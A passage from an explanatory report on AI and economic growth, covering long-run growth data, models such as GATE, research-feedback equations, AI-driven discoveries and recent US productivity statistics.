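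Researchers estimate the world's population in 10,000 BCE from the number of people that a given kind of hunting or farming could have fed. Roodman cites error margins of 100 percent for that date, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700, and gives the oldest figures about a third as much weight as modern ones.

Figures for earlier periods are even weaker. Kremer and Roodman both used estimates published in 1960, which Hanson dismissed as "forty year old speculations". Hanson's replacements may be no better. One of them, a population of half a million, comes from a 1984 paper that seems to contain an arithmetic error. Roodman found that the paper's own numbers give nearly 10 million.

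Income is even harder to estimate. Roodman assumes $400 a year per person for 10,000 BCE and earlier, then fills many later gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. After the Black Death, this method makes average world income fall slightly, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer. The curve is therefore smooth partly because of how researchers filled the gaps.

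However, no plausible correction would remove the acceleration. At 1 percent a year, an economy grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand years, so ancient growth must have been far slower than modern growth. The data are much less useful for deciding whether growth followed a smooth curve or came in a few jumps. This matters for AI because a smooth curve would suggest that a larger economy tends to grow faster, as the feedback between people and ideas implies. Jumps could have had separate causes, and would be little help in predicting when another will come.

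### Two centuries of steady growth

Recent history supports the opposite forecast. Roodman estimates that US income per person has grown 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Growth has stayed close to 2 percent since the late nineteenth century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. If none of these visibly raised the trend, there is good reason to doubt that the next great invention will.

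Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tries to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. In the late nineteenth century, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became better off. Higher output no longer produced more workers and inventors, so the feedback that had accelerated growth stopped. AI could restart it, because a richer economy could build more AI systems, which would produce more output and more ideas.

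This explanation is plausible, but US income per person kept growing at about the same rate even as population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If ideas come from people, progress should have slowed. Davidson points out that the number of researchers kept growing quickly, which could have made up for slower population growth. The number of researchers can't grow that quickly forever, so the same theory implies that growth will fade this century if AI doesn't take over from human researchers.

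Erdil and Besiroglu accept the steady trend as a good reason to doubt most claims about new technologies. They wouldn't expect even cheap nuclear fusion to cause explosive growth. But they argue that none of the earlier inventions replaced labour in general. An electric motor still needed someone to run the machine, and a computer needed someone to decide what it should calculate, so the number of people continued to limit the economy.

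The reply works for AI that can do nearly everything people do, but it is much weaker for AI that takes over half of all tasks. If Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation are roughly right, machines have already taken over that share without raising trend growth. A forecaster who doubts that AI will replace most labour can therefore accept the whole theory and still expect 2 percent growth.

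### Nine objections to explosive growth

Assuming that AI can do most or all economic work, Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent growth of 30 percent a year.

| Objection | Their main reply | Likely to prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Restrictions would have to hold worldwide for decades | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or machinery will run short | The world uses only a small part of its land and energy | Unlikely |
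| Automation will be slow | It should take 40 years at most | Unlikely |
| AI will be too hard to control or trust | Even partial automation would raise output greatly | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Past errors have been small | Unlikely |
| Research will become too difficult | Cheap AI workers might be enough | Very unlikely |
| People will prefer human workers | They probably will for only 5 to 10 percent of tasks | Very unlikely |
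| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | They didn't replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws limit growth | The economy is still far from those limits | Very unlikely |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a valuable technology will spread to rival countries, but weaker evidence that governments can't limit its use at home. They have limited the use of nuclear power, for example. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because a country that held back could lose a military advantage.

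Land and energy would allow explosive growth, but not for long. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of the world's habitable land, and people use roughly a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if the economy used land and energy no more efficiently than it does now. At 30 percent a year, that would take less than 18 years.

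The speed of automation may matter more. If full automation would eventually make the world economy 10,000 times as large, growth would average 12 percent a year over an 80-year transition and 30 percent over a 35-year one. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition will take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, because computing power for AI is growing so quickly. But computing power is only one of the obstacles, and factories took about four decades to make good use of electric motors.

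Objections that are each unlikely to be right can still be serious when taken together. If the five "unlikely" objections each had a 15 percent chance of being right, the other four each had a 5 percent chance, and all were independent, the chance that none of them applied would be only 36 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent, since AI that could overcome one obstacle could probably overcome others. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50 percent if AI becomes able to do nearly all work, and consider anything below 20 percent unreasonable. They report that Davidson's tentative figure was 30 percent.

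### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model of how this might unfold year by year. In it, the world invests in chips and in research on AI hardware and software. AI takes over more tasks as computing power grows, and the extra output pays for more investment. The previous section's figure of growth above 20 percent with 30 percent of tasks automated comes from this model. For growth to exceed 30 percent in the model, AI must automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

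Such high growth may seem surprising when people still do most of the work. GATE sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.6. With that value and an unchanged stock of machines, the earlier formula for free tasks implies that making 30 percent of tasks free would raise output by about 80 percent. This one-time gain produces very fast growth only if it comes within a few years, so the model's result depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over the tasks.

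In GATE this happens very fast, because a single planner with perfect foresight decides how much the whole world invests. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, more than a hundred times actual spending, which the model's builders roughly estimate at $200 billion. Growth reaches 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI itself considers extremely unlikely.

The model also favours fast growth by assuming that workers who lose their tasks to AI move to new ones immediately, and that land and natural resources never run short. It doesn't distinguish office work from physical work, so it doesn't account for possible limits on how many robots can be built. On the other hand, it leaves out any effect of AI on technology outside computing, which could make growth faster.

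Epoch AI then made three of the assumptions more cautious. In this version, developers gained less from their research, investors doubted that AI could ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never found new tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around the point of full automation.

Epoch AI suggests that the world may be investing too little in AI, but admits that investors may see problems that the model leaves out. Because the model overstates first-year investment so much, it is a poor guide to dates. But it weakens the objection that bottlenecks will keep growth low, since bottlenecks of ordinary strength don't do so in the model if automation is fast enough.

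### Catch-up growth in East Asia

The nearest modern precedent for such rates is the growth of poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best year. An economy that grows by 10 percent a year for 30 years becomes 17 times as large. China's growth is strong evidence that a large country can build factories, housing and power stations several times as fast as rich countries usually do.

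But explosive growth would be twice the rate of China's best year and three times its sustained rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could close this gap by helping with construction, which is possible but untested.

China also had advantages that the world as a whole would lack. It could adopt technology that other countries had already developed and sell its products to richer customers. Such growth slows as a country catches up, as it did in Japan, and the most advanced economies have no more advanced technology to copy.

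AI might give rich countries some catch-up growth of their own. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that most people live far below the standard of their country's wealthiest residents, and that raising everyone to that standard would multiply output many times without new technology. AI workers could provide everyone with private tutors or personal assistants, but they could not give everyone a house on the best street. Once most people had the services that only the rich can now afford, further growth would depend more on new inventions.

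## Faster invention: what happens if AI does research

Most inventions improve a single product or process, but a few, such as the industrial laboratory, make inventing easier. Thomas Edison opened one at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876, and large companies such as General Electric later hired scientists to look for new products full time.

Hybrid corn is the classic example from farming. American plant breeders learned to cross inbred lines of corn to produce more vigorous seed. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called this "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use it to develop a new variety for each region. They had to repeat much of the work for each variety, so farmers in Alabama got suitable seed years after farmers in Iowa.

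US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year even as corn yields rose several-fold and industrial laboratories produced nylon and the transistor. Anyone who expects AI to raise growth by speeding up research has to explain why the earlier improvements in inventing that led to these advances didn't raise it.

### Why doubling research doesn't double growth for good

Growth economists often describe research with an equation like this:

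*growth of ideas = constant × (research input)^λ × (stock of ideas)^(−β)*

The stock of ideas is everything people know that makes the economy more productive. Research input is the number of researchers, or the money spent on research. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Models in which β is above zero are called semi-endogenous, because growth comes from research but its long-run rate depends on how fast research input can grow.

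*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures the difficulty by comparing growth with research effort. US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while total factor productivity growth fell by somewhat less than half, so growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 41.

Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual fields, because a national average could mislead if the economy was spreading its researchers over more products. The number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. Progress per researcher in seed yields, including those of corn, fell by about 5 percent a year. Research on cancer and heart disease showed a similar decline.

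Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes this interpretation. The argument can't be settled with national figures, because they measure ideas by the growth that follows. Growth per researcher would also fall if researchers were finding as many good ideas as ever but firms were making less use of them. AI's discoveries might then go unused too. This explanation is less convincing for chips, where the measure is a physical property of the product.

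Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.1 for β from Bloom and colleagues, with λ set at 1. Research effort must then rise by 3.1 percent for each 1 percent rise in TFP to keep growth at the same rate.

Suppose TFP is growing by 1 percent a year when AI suddenly doubles research input. After that, research input grows at its old rate, so it stays at twice what it would have been without AI. The table shows what the equation implies.

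| Years after the doubling | TFP growth (percent a year) | TFP compared with its old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | The same |
| 5 | 1.7 | 4 percent higher |
| 10 | 1.6 | 8 percent higher |
| 20 | 1.4 | 13 percent higher |
| 50 | 1.1 | 21 percent higher |
| Eventually | 1.0 | 25 percent higher |

Growth doubles at first, but the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas, and growth slowly returns to 1 percent. The doubling has a level effect that takes decades to appear in full.

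Steady growth therefore needs more and more research. Korinek and colleagues calculate that US research spending has to grow by about 4.8 percent a year to keep ideas growing at their usual pace, while GDP without AI grows by only 2 percent. They assume that research rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030. If that trend continued, research would take up 14 percent of GDP by the mid-2070s. So even if AI did an enormous amount of research, it might only keep growth from slowing.

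This may be why the industrial laboratory and hybrid corn left no visible mark on trend growth. Without them, it might have slowed.

### The condition for acceleration

The effect of a one-time increase in research wears off, but the amount of research can keep rising because technology improves. Better technology makes the economy richer, so it can afford more research. If AI does the research, better chips and software also allow more of it for the same money.

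Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in technology raises research input by η percent. Growth then accelerates if:

*λ × η > β*

For growth to accelerate, each gain in technology must add more research capacity than the growing difficulty of finding ideas takes away. If the two effects are equal, growth is steady. If the gain adds less, growth fades unless research input also rises for some other reason.

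The US economy as a whole is far from meeting this condition. In the units that Korinek and colleagues use, β is 2.86, but a 1 percent gain in ideas raises GDP and the research budget by only about 1 percent. Part of the 2.86 reflects researchers' pay, which rises as the economy gets richer. The cost of AI systems that do research need not rise with wages. Without that part, β would be 1.86, and a research budget that grew only in line with GDP would still grow too slowly.

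Computing looks much more promising. According to Bloom and colleagues, chip density grew by about 35 percent a year, while the number of researchers needed grew by 6.8 percent a year. Each 1 percent improvement therefore required only about 0.2 percent more researchers. If AI did all the research, and 1 percent better chips allowed 1 percent more of it, research capacity would grow by about five times the increase needed.

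But engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades, so part of this feedback loop already existed. Progress still didn't accelerate, and companies needed 18 times as many researchers. A feedback loop can be too weak to accelerate progress when people still do much of the work.

### Two models with very different answers

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research connected by two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

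Progress can accelerate when two fields add to each other's research, even if neither field could accelerate alone. Suppose that for every 1 percent they improve, AI software and laboratory robots each need 1.5 percent more research to keep improving at the same rate, and that a 1 percent improvement in either one adds 1 percent to research in both. If only the software improves by 1 percent, research on it rises by 1 percent, less than the 1.5 percent it needs, and progress slows. If both improve by 1 percent, research in each field rises by 2 percent, and progress accelerates.

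Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 percent automation in the other sectors, growth in the simulation became infinite within six years. Those six years can't be counted from 2026, because they depend on AI automating all software research.

Anton Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the economic scenarios for 2030, but research plays a tiny role in the scenarios. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030. The table shows where the two models differ.

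| | Korinek and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How AI increases research | It raises GDP, and research gets a set share | It takes over research tasks, including all those in software |
| Do discoveries improve AI? | No, each scenario fixes AI's progress in advance | Yes, progress in one field speeds up others |
| Period | To 2030 | Until growth explodes or settles down |
| Result | Stock of ideas 0.07 to 0.61 percent higher by 2030 | Infinite growth within six years in one simulation |

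In the extreme scenario, research input in 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI. An increase of that size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of the extra research input comes in the last two years, so very little of that gain arrives by 2030.

The result depends more on the size of the increase in research input than on the equation. If AI immediately multiplied research input by ten, the stock of ideas would be 39 percent above its old path after four years under the same equation, assuming no duplicated research. If ten times the research produced only about three times the discoveries (a λ of 0.5, with β adjusted to match past growth), the gain would be about 13 percent, more than 20 times the figure in the extreme scenario.

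Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is probably a lower bound. Their model can't produce an explosion because it leaves out how discoveries lead to further automation. It is a reasonable guide if AI helps research about as much as it helps other work. If AI takes over most research, the paper by Davidson and colleagues is the better guide, though its result still depends on how hard the remaining steps are to automate.

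Aghion and colleagues show that such steps can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the search for ideas. In an appendix, they consider whether AI could slow growth or even end it. If AI lets rivals quickly copy or improve on a new product, its inventor may not have time to recover the cost of developing it. Firms would then spend less on human researchers, which could stop progress if some steps still needed them. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

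### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s that a machine smarter than people would design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". AI researchers now use AI in their work. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, this could be the start of Good's feedback loop or just another improvement in tools, as when programmers stopped writing machine code and accountants replaced paper with spreadsheets.

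OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) provides unusually direct evidence by tracking how well the company's models predict unseen text after the first stage of training. The research group METR calculated from these figures that the prediction error had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, whereas past experience would have suggested a slowdown.

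This is strong evidence that progress accelerated at one company, on one measure, but weaker evidence that AI was the cause. OpenAI may also have had more computing power, or its staff may have made an important discovery. The text was OpenAI's own code, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. To test the condition for acceleration, economists would also need to know how much research input had risen, including the work AI did.

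Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that ten times more computing power would make work on the company's Gemini models about five times faster. If so, doubling computing power would speed up the work by about 60 percent.

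AI researchers run on the same scarce chips as an AI company's other work. Inference Magazine guesses that companies use about 60 percent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and only 10 percent for experiments. It concludes that a company should not run AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best people.

That conclusion goes too far. AI can also save time or computing power by writing the code for an experiment, noticing early that it is failing, or finding a more efficient way to run it. But the shortage of chips is a good reason not to expect a million AI researchers to work a million times as fast as one. Making more chips requires factories, which software can't build by itself.

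### What the results in mathematics and biology show

AI's clearest successes in research are in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had defeated mathematicians for decades. AI can now do original mathematical research at the highest level.

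The economic value of such results is less clear. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under certain conditions, but that doesn't by itself give anyone a better aircraft or pump.

A result on matrix multiplication is more relevant to the economy, because AI systems spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI found a faster method and then proved that, for very large matrices, no method can do fundamentally better. The number of steps grows as the matrix's size to the power of 2.25, compared with about 2.37 for the best earlier method.

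It is unclear whether the new method will save any electricity. Most earlier methods with record exponents were useless in practice because they were faster only for matrices far larger than anyone used. The proof is also an example of a line of research being exhausted, since no amount of AI research can lower that exponent further.

Mathematicians and computer scientists are already struggling to absorb AI's output. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 papers for its 2027 meeting, up from about 800 for each of the previous two, even though its committee had limited each author to five. The committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Counting papers would therefore overstate the growth in research, since some of the additional papers only made more work for reviewers.

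Experiments usually limit how fast biology progresses. CNN reported in October 2026 that about 950 of Anthropic's AI agents had found an enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembled CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knew what it did.

In November 2026, OpenAI tested proteins that its GPT-6.2 model had helped design. About 11 percent of them attached to their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. That is useful progress, since a laboratory would need to make only about nine designs to get one that attached. But many proteins that attach to a target never become medicines.

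People also dispute how much credit AI deserves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up a method after hearing of unpublished work on Navier–Stokes, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. A Copenhagen team had shared with Anthropic's model an unpublished finding much like the enzyme discovery. These disputes matter for growth because, if AI needs an expert to point it in the right direction, the number of experts still limits research.

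### From a discovery to higher output

A discovery raises productivity only after someone has tested it, built it and put it to use. Some of these steps delay the benefit, while others limit how much of it the economy gets.

Suppose AI gives us ten times as many promising drugs to test, and each needs six years of trials. If hospitals can run ten times as many trials, patients will get ten times as many new drugs after six years. But if hospitals can run only as many trials as before, the number of new drugs won't rise unless the candidates are better.

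AI could make drug candidates better. If one drug in ten now succeeds in trials and AI raised that to two in ten, trials at the same hospitals would yield twice as many medicines. A higher success rate would therefore be much better evidence of faster growth than a longer list of candidates.

Inference Magazine looked at chips, robotics and biomedical research, and expects the most likely limit in general to be the number of experiments laboratories can run. It still forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end, which would be extraordinary for a rich country.

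Delays do more damage to a feedback loop than to a single discovery because they recur in every round. If each round requires a new chip factory that takes three years to build, and each factory lets the economy double its research and production, growth can't exceed about 26 percent a year. If builders cut the time to one year, the limit rises to 100 percent.

Software can avoid most of these delays, because a company can install a better program on its existing chips the same day. A loop confined to software could therefore run very fast, and software is the part of AI research most likely to accelerate first. But if software designs a better battery, people or machines still have to build the factory that makes it.

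## What productivity data show so far

By late 2026, researchers had tested generative AI with customer service agents, programmers, consultants and writers, most of whom got more done. Most executives, however, saw no difference in their firms' overall productivity.

The table starts with the newest results. Apart from the two on programmers, they come from Hazan.

| Published | People studied | Work | Result |
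|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia | Running their firms | Over 80 percent reported no change in sales per employee in three years |
| 2026 | More than 100,000 developers on GitHub | Programming | 180 percent more code changes, 50 percent more projects |
| 2025 | Experienced programmers | Their own projects | 19 percent slower with early-2025 tools |
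| 2025 | 5,172 customer service agents | Solving customers' problems | 14 percent more problems solved per hour |
| 2023 | 758 consultants | Tasks that suited AI | 12 percent more tasks, done 25 percent faster |
| 2023 | The same group | A task beyond the AI's abilities | About a fifth less likely to get the right answer |
| 2023 | Professionals | Writing | 40 percent less time, 18 percent better quality |

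The share of the executives' firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent between early 2025 and early 2026. But some of these firms may hardly use it, and the three-year period began before many had adopted it. The survey is good evidence that ordinary firms had not made large gains, but weaker evidence about firms that use AI heavily.

In the customer service study, newcomers and less skilled agents solved 35 percent more problems per hour, while the most experienced gained little or nothing. The AI seems to have passed on the methods of the best agents. If so, a firm full of experts would gain much less than the study's average.

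The consultants using GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, also produced work of 40 percent higher quality on tasks that suited it, but they often trusted its wrong answer on a task that didn't. Models have improved a great deal since and may now be able to do that task, but users still have to judge when to rely on AI.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a review that found average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces.

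### Why gains on tasks don't add up

Someone who writes a report in 40 percent less time can write 67 percent more reports in the same hours, but the extra reports are useful only if someone wants them. Similarly, customers don't have more problems just because support agents solve them faster. The firm gains only if it employs fewer agents or gives them other useful work. If the agents just have more idle time, sales per employee stay the same.

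Most work also still happens without AI. Narayanan's slides put generative AI's share of US work hours at 0.5 to 3.5 percent. If people get 15 to 30 percent more done in those hours, total output rises by 0.1 to 1 percent. The Economist made a similar calculation and also found a modest effect. Use has grown since, but even at 14 percent of hours, four times the 3.5 percent figure, the gain would be about 4 percent, spread over several years.

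Hazan cites a 2026 study by the software company Workday, which found that reviewing and correcting AI's work used up 37 to 40 percent of the time AI saved. At that rate, an employee who seems to save ten hours a month would save about six after checking.

A firm can also gain at the expense of its rivals. If AI helps one law firm write better bids and win clients from another, the first firm's sales per employee rise and the second's fall, but the country produces no more legal work than before. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) adds that AI can lower the quality of work when it encourages people to multitask or to rely on it too much.

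Trials can also miss the gains from reorganisation, because they usually give people AI and leave the rest of the job alone.

Companies describe AI's effects more favourably to investors. According to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, where they present their results. The researchers went through 490,000 calls, according to Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026). But the national data showed no clear effect, and executives have an obvious reason to sound successful.

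### The official totals

US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the same quarter of 2020. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2 percent. The table shows figures in percent from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first row covers private business except farms, the usual headline measure.

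| Sector | Third quarter, annual rate | Over four quarters | Per year since late 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Manufacturing | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Nonfinancial corporations | 8.9 | 5.0 | – |

Productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, well above the weak 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019. But this growth is not yet unusual, because the average since 1947 is almost the same, at 2.2 percent.

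One quarter of productivity data proves very little. The Bureau first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter and by 2.1 percent over four quarters. Within weeks it raised the quarterly figure to 4.9 percent, almost entirely because it revised output upwards. That 1.3-point revision is larger than the 0.8-point gap in productivity growth between the current business cycle and the last one. Yet it came from raising the estimate of output per hour by only about 0.3 percent, because converting quarterly growth to an annual rate multiplies it by about four.

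Economists explained the jump in ways that didn't depend on AI use. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics credits investment in equipment and research. He also thinks people who found better jobs after the pandemic have stayed long enough to become good at them. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) suggests the jump could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month while the economy grew quickly.

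Longer periods are more informative. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) reports that business output per hour has grown 2.5 percent a year since early 2023, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent in the computer boom. According to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026), the bank found that investment and heavier use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 percentage points of the recent 2.5, nearly double their earlier contribution. They therefore explain roughly 0.6 points of the one-point increase.

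### How data centres raise GDP before anyone uses them

Some of the third-quarter growth came from building AI systems. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the government raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, partly because businesses had invested more in AI infrastructure and software. Consumers had also spent more.

This kind of spending can raise output per hour even before the equipment is used. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion of goods and services in a billion hours of work. A company then spends $2 billion on a data centre, half of it on imported chips. GDP excludes imports, so it rises by $1 billion. If the domestic part takes 4 million extra hours of work, output per hour in the whole economy rises by about 0.6 percent before the data centre starts running.

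The effect on growth lasts only while spending keeps rising. If the company built an identical data centre the next year, output would stay at its new level and productivity growth would return to zero. If it built nothing, measured productivity would fall.

Economists disagree about how much AI investment has added to growth. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from an investment manager, argues that AI investment produced much of the recent GDP growth with little labour. But Hazan quotes Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, as saying that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. Imports could explain much of the difference, since spending on foreign chips doesn't add to American output.

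A finished data centre counts as capital. It raises output per hour if customers use it, but if companies have built it ahead of demand, the economy has more capital and little more output, so TFP falls. Weak TFP growth during a building boom is therefore compatible with either large gains later or a lot of wasted money.

### Has the harvest begun?

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the statistics finally showed AI's gains. He thought the United States was moving from the J-curve's investment phase to a "harvest phase". *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma 2026) describes the evidence. The government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent that year, nearly double its average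 over the previous decade.

Producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity, but the evidence that AI caused the increase is much weaker. Brynjolfsson found a small group of "power users" who used AI agents to finish whole projects in hours instead of weeks, but he also accepted that many businesses barely used AI. A small group would need enormous gains to raise national productivity noticeably.

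Later data gave the claim mixed support. When Brynjolfsson wrote, estimates put GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 at about 3.7 percent. Brown now puts it at 0.2 percent. Business output grew faster, by 2.2 percent, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). But the same page, updated in August, shows business output per hour growing at annual rates of only 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.2 percent in the second. The strong third quarter followed. Brynjolfsson had said that several more periods of sustained growth were needed to confirm a trend, and growth in 2026 has so far been too uneven to meet that test.

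In the Federal Reserve staff paper published in November 2026, Carollo and colleagues disagree about the cause. They find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects developments that began before generative AI spread. In the Economic Innovation Group essay, Syverson likewise notes that productivity accelerated when AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy. Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic ended, which fits the timing of the acceleration better.

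This is a strong argument that AI did not start the acceleration, but a weaker one against AI's role in 2026, because AI may have replaced the earlier causes as they faded. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, before the third-quarter surge. They too expect large and lasting gains from AI eventually.

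### Luck's case that firms were shedding spare workers

Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at CSIS, a Washington think tank, offers a more sceptical explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover quickly, and that they have since let their headcount fall.

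A hotel might employ 100 people but have work for only 90. If ten leave and the hotel doesn't replace them, output per worker gets a one-time increase of 11 percent with no new technology.

Luck compares the years since 2022 with 2013 to 2019. Output grew at about the same rate in both periods, but growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Luck accepts that AI could produce this pattern by replacing workers. But growth in capital slowed too, which is hard to reconcile with firms investing heavily in machines to do the work. (The San Francisco Fed's finding that investment contributed more than before doesn't contradict this. Capital per hour can rise faster even as capital slows, if hours slow by more.)

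Luck also relies on the San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted TFP. If a factory adds a night shift without buying machines, some of the extra output shows up as ordinary TFP growth, because the factory's recorded capital hasn't changed. The adjusted series subtracts an estimate of how much harder firms are working their staff and equipment. Over the four quarters to early 2026, adjusted TFP grew by 0.07 percent, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent.

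The next release was weaker still. The San Francisco Fed reports that ordinary TFP grew 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. Heavier use of workers and equipment added about 1.5 points, so TFP adjusted for that use fell 0.4 percent.

That fall doesn't mean technology got worse, because the quarterly figures ranged from growth of 2.4 percent to a fall of 2.2 percent, far more than technology can plausibly change in a year. Nobody can observe effort directly, so adjusting for it adds errors. The series also misses the unrecorded investment behind the J-curve. Still, if AI were already making the whole economy much more efficient, economists would expect to see it in this series, and they don't.

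### Do the industries that use AI gain more?

If AI caused the acceleration in productivity, the industries that use it most should have accelerated most. Luck tested this with six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the measures predicted where productivity had accelerated by 2024, or where growth in hours worked had slowed. An industry's surplus of workers in 2021 did predict where growth in hours slowed, even after Luck accounted for AI exposure.

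These results make a large effect from AI by 2024 unlikely, but the industry data end that year, before coding agents became widely useful. The surplus workers also explain the slowdown in hours better than they explain the latest productivity figures. They could account for productivity growth in 2026 only if firms had spent five years shedding staff hired by 2021.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed paper by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), compared industries from late 2023 to mid-2025. Productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. But AI use explained only about 3 percent of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to national growth had changed since the 2010s.

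The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Industries such as software were improving quickly long before ChatGPT and were also early to adopt AI, so a comparison of growth rates will favour heavy AI users even if AI has had no effect. Luck's test avoids much of this problem by checking whether growth sped up. Syverson also compared changes in contributions and found a positive link with AI use, but it was weak enough to be due to chance. The link was more than twice as strong without retail, which improved a lot while using little AI, though Syverson admits that excluding an industry that doesn't fit the pattern is risky.

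The best sign that AI is affecting productivity comes from the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. The sector's average annual growth since 2010 was 7.7 percent.

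Even this evidence is ambiguous, because the sector sells AI as well as using it. A data centre that rents out more computing power raises the sector's output per worker even if its customers gain nothing. The sector is also small. If it made up 5 percent of the economy, its extra six percentage points of growth would add only 0.3 points to the national rate.

### Is this the 1990s again?

During the computer boom, output grew about 5 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, compared with a norm of 3 percent, according to CSIS, and firms were hiring. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, productivity rose mainly because firms cut hours faster than output. Luck thinks recent years look more like 2009. They also differ from the quiet years before the computer boom, when hours were still rising.

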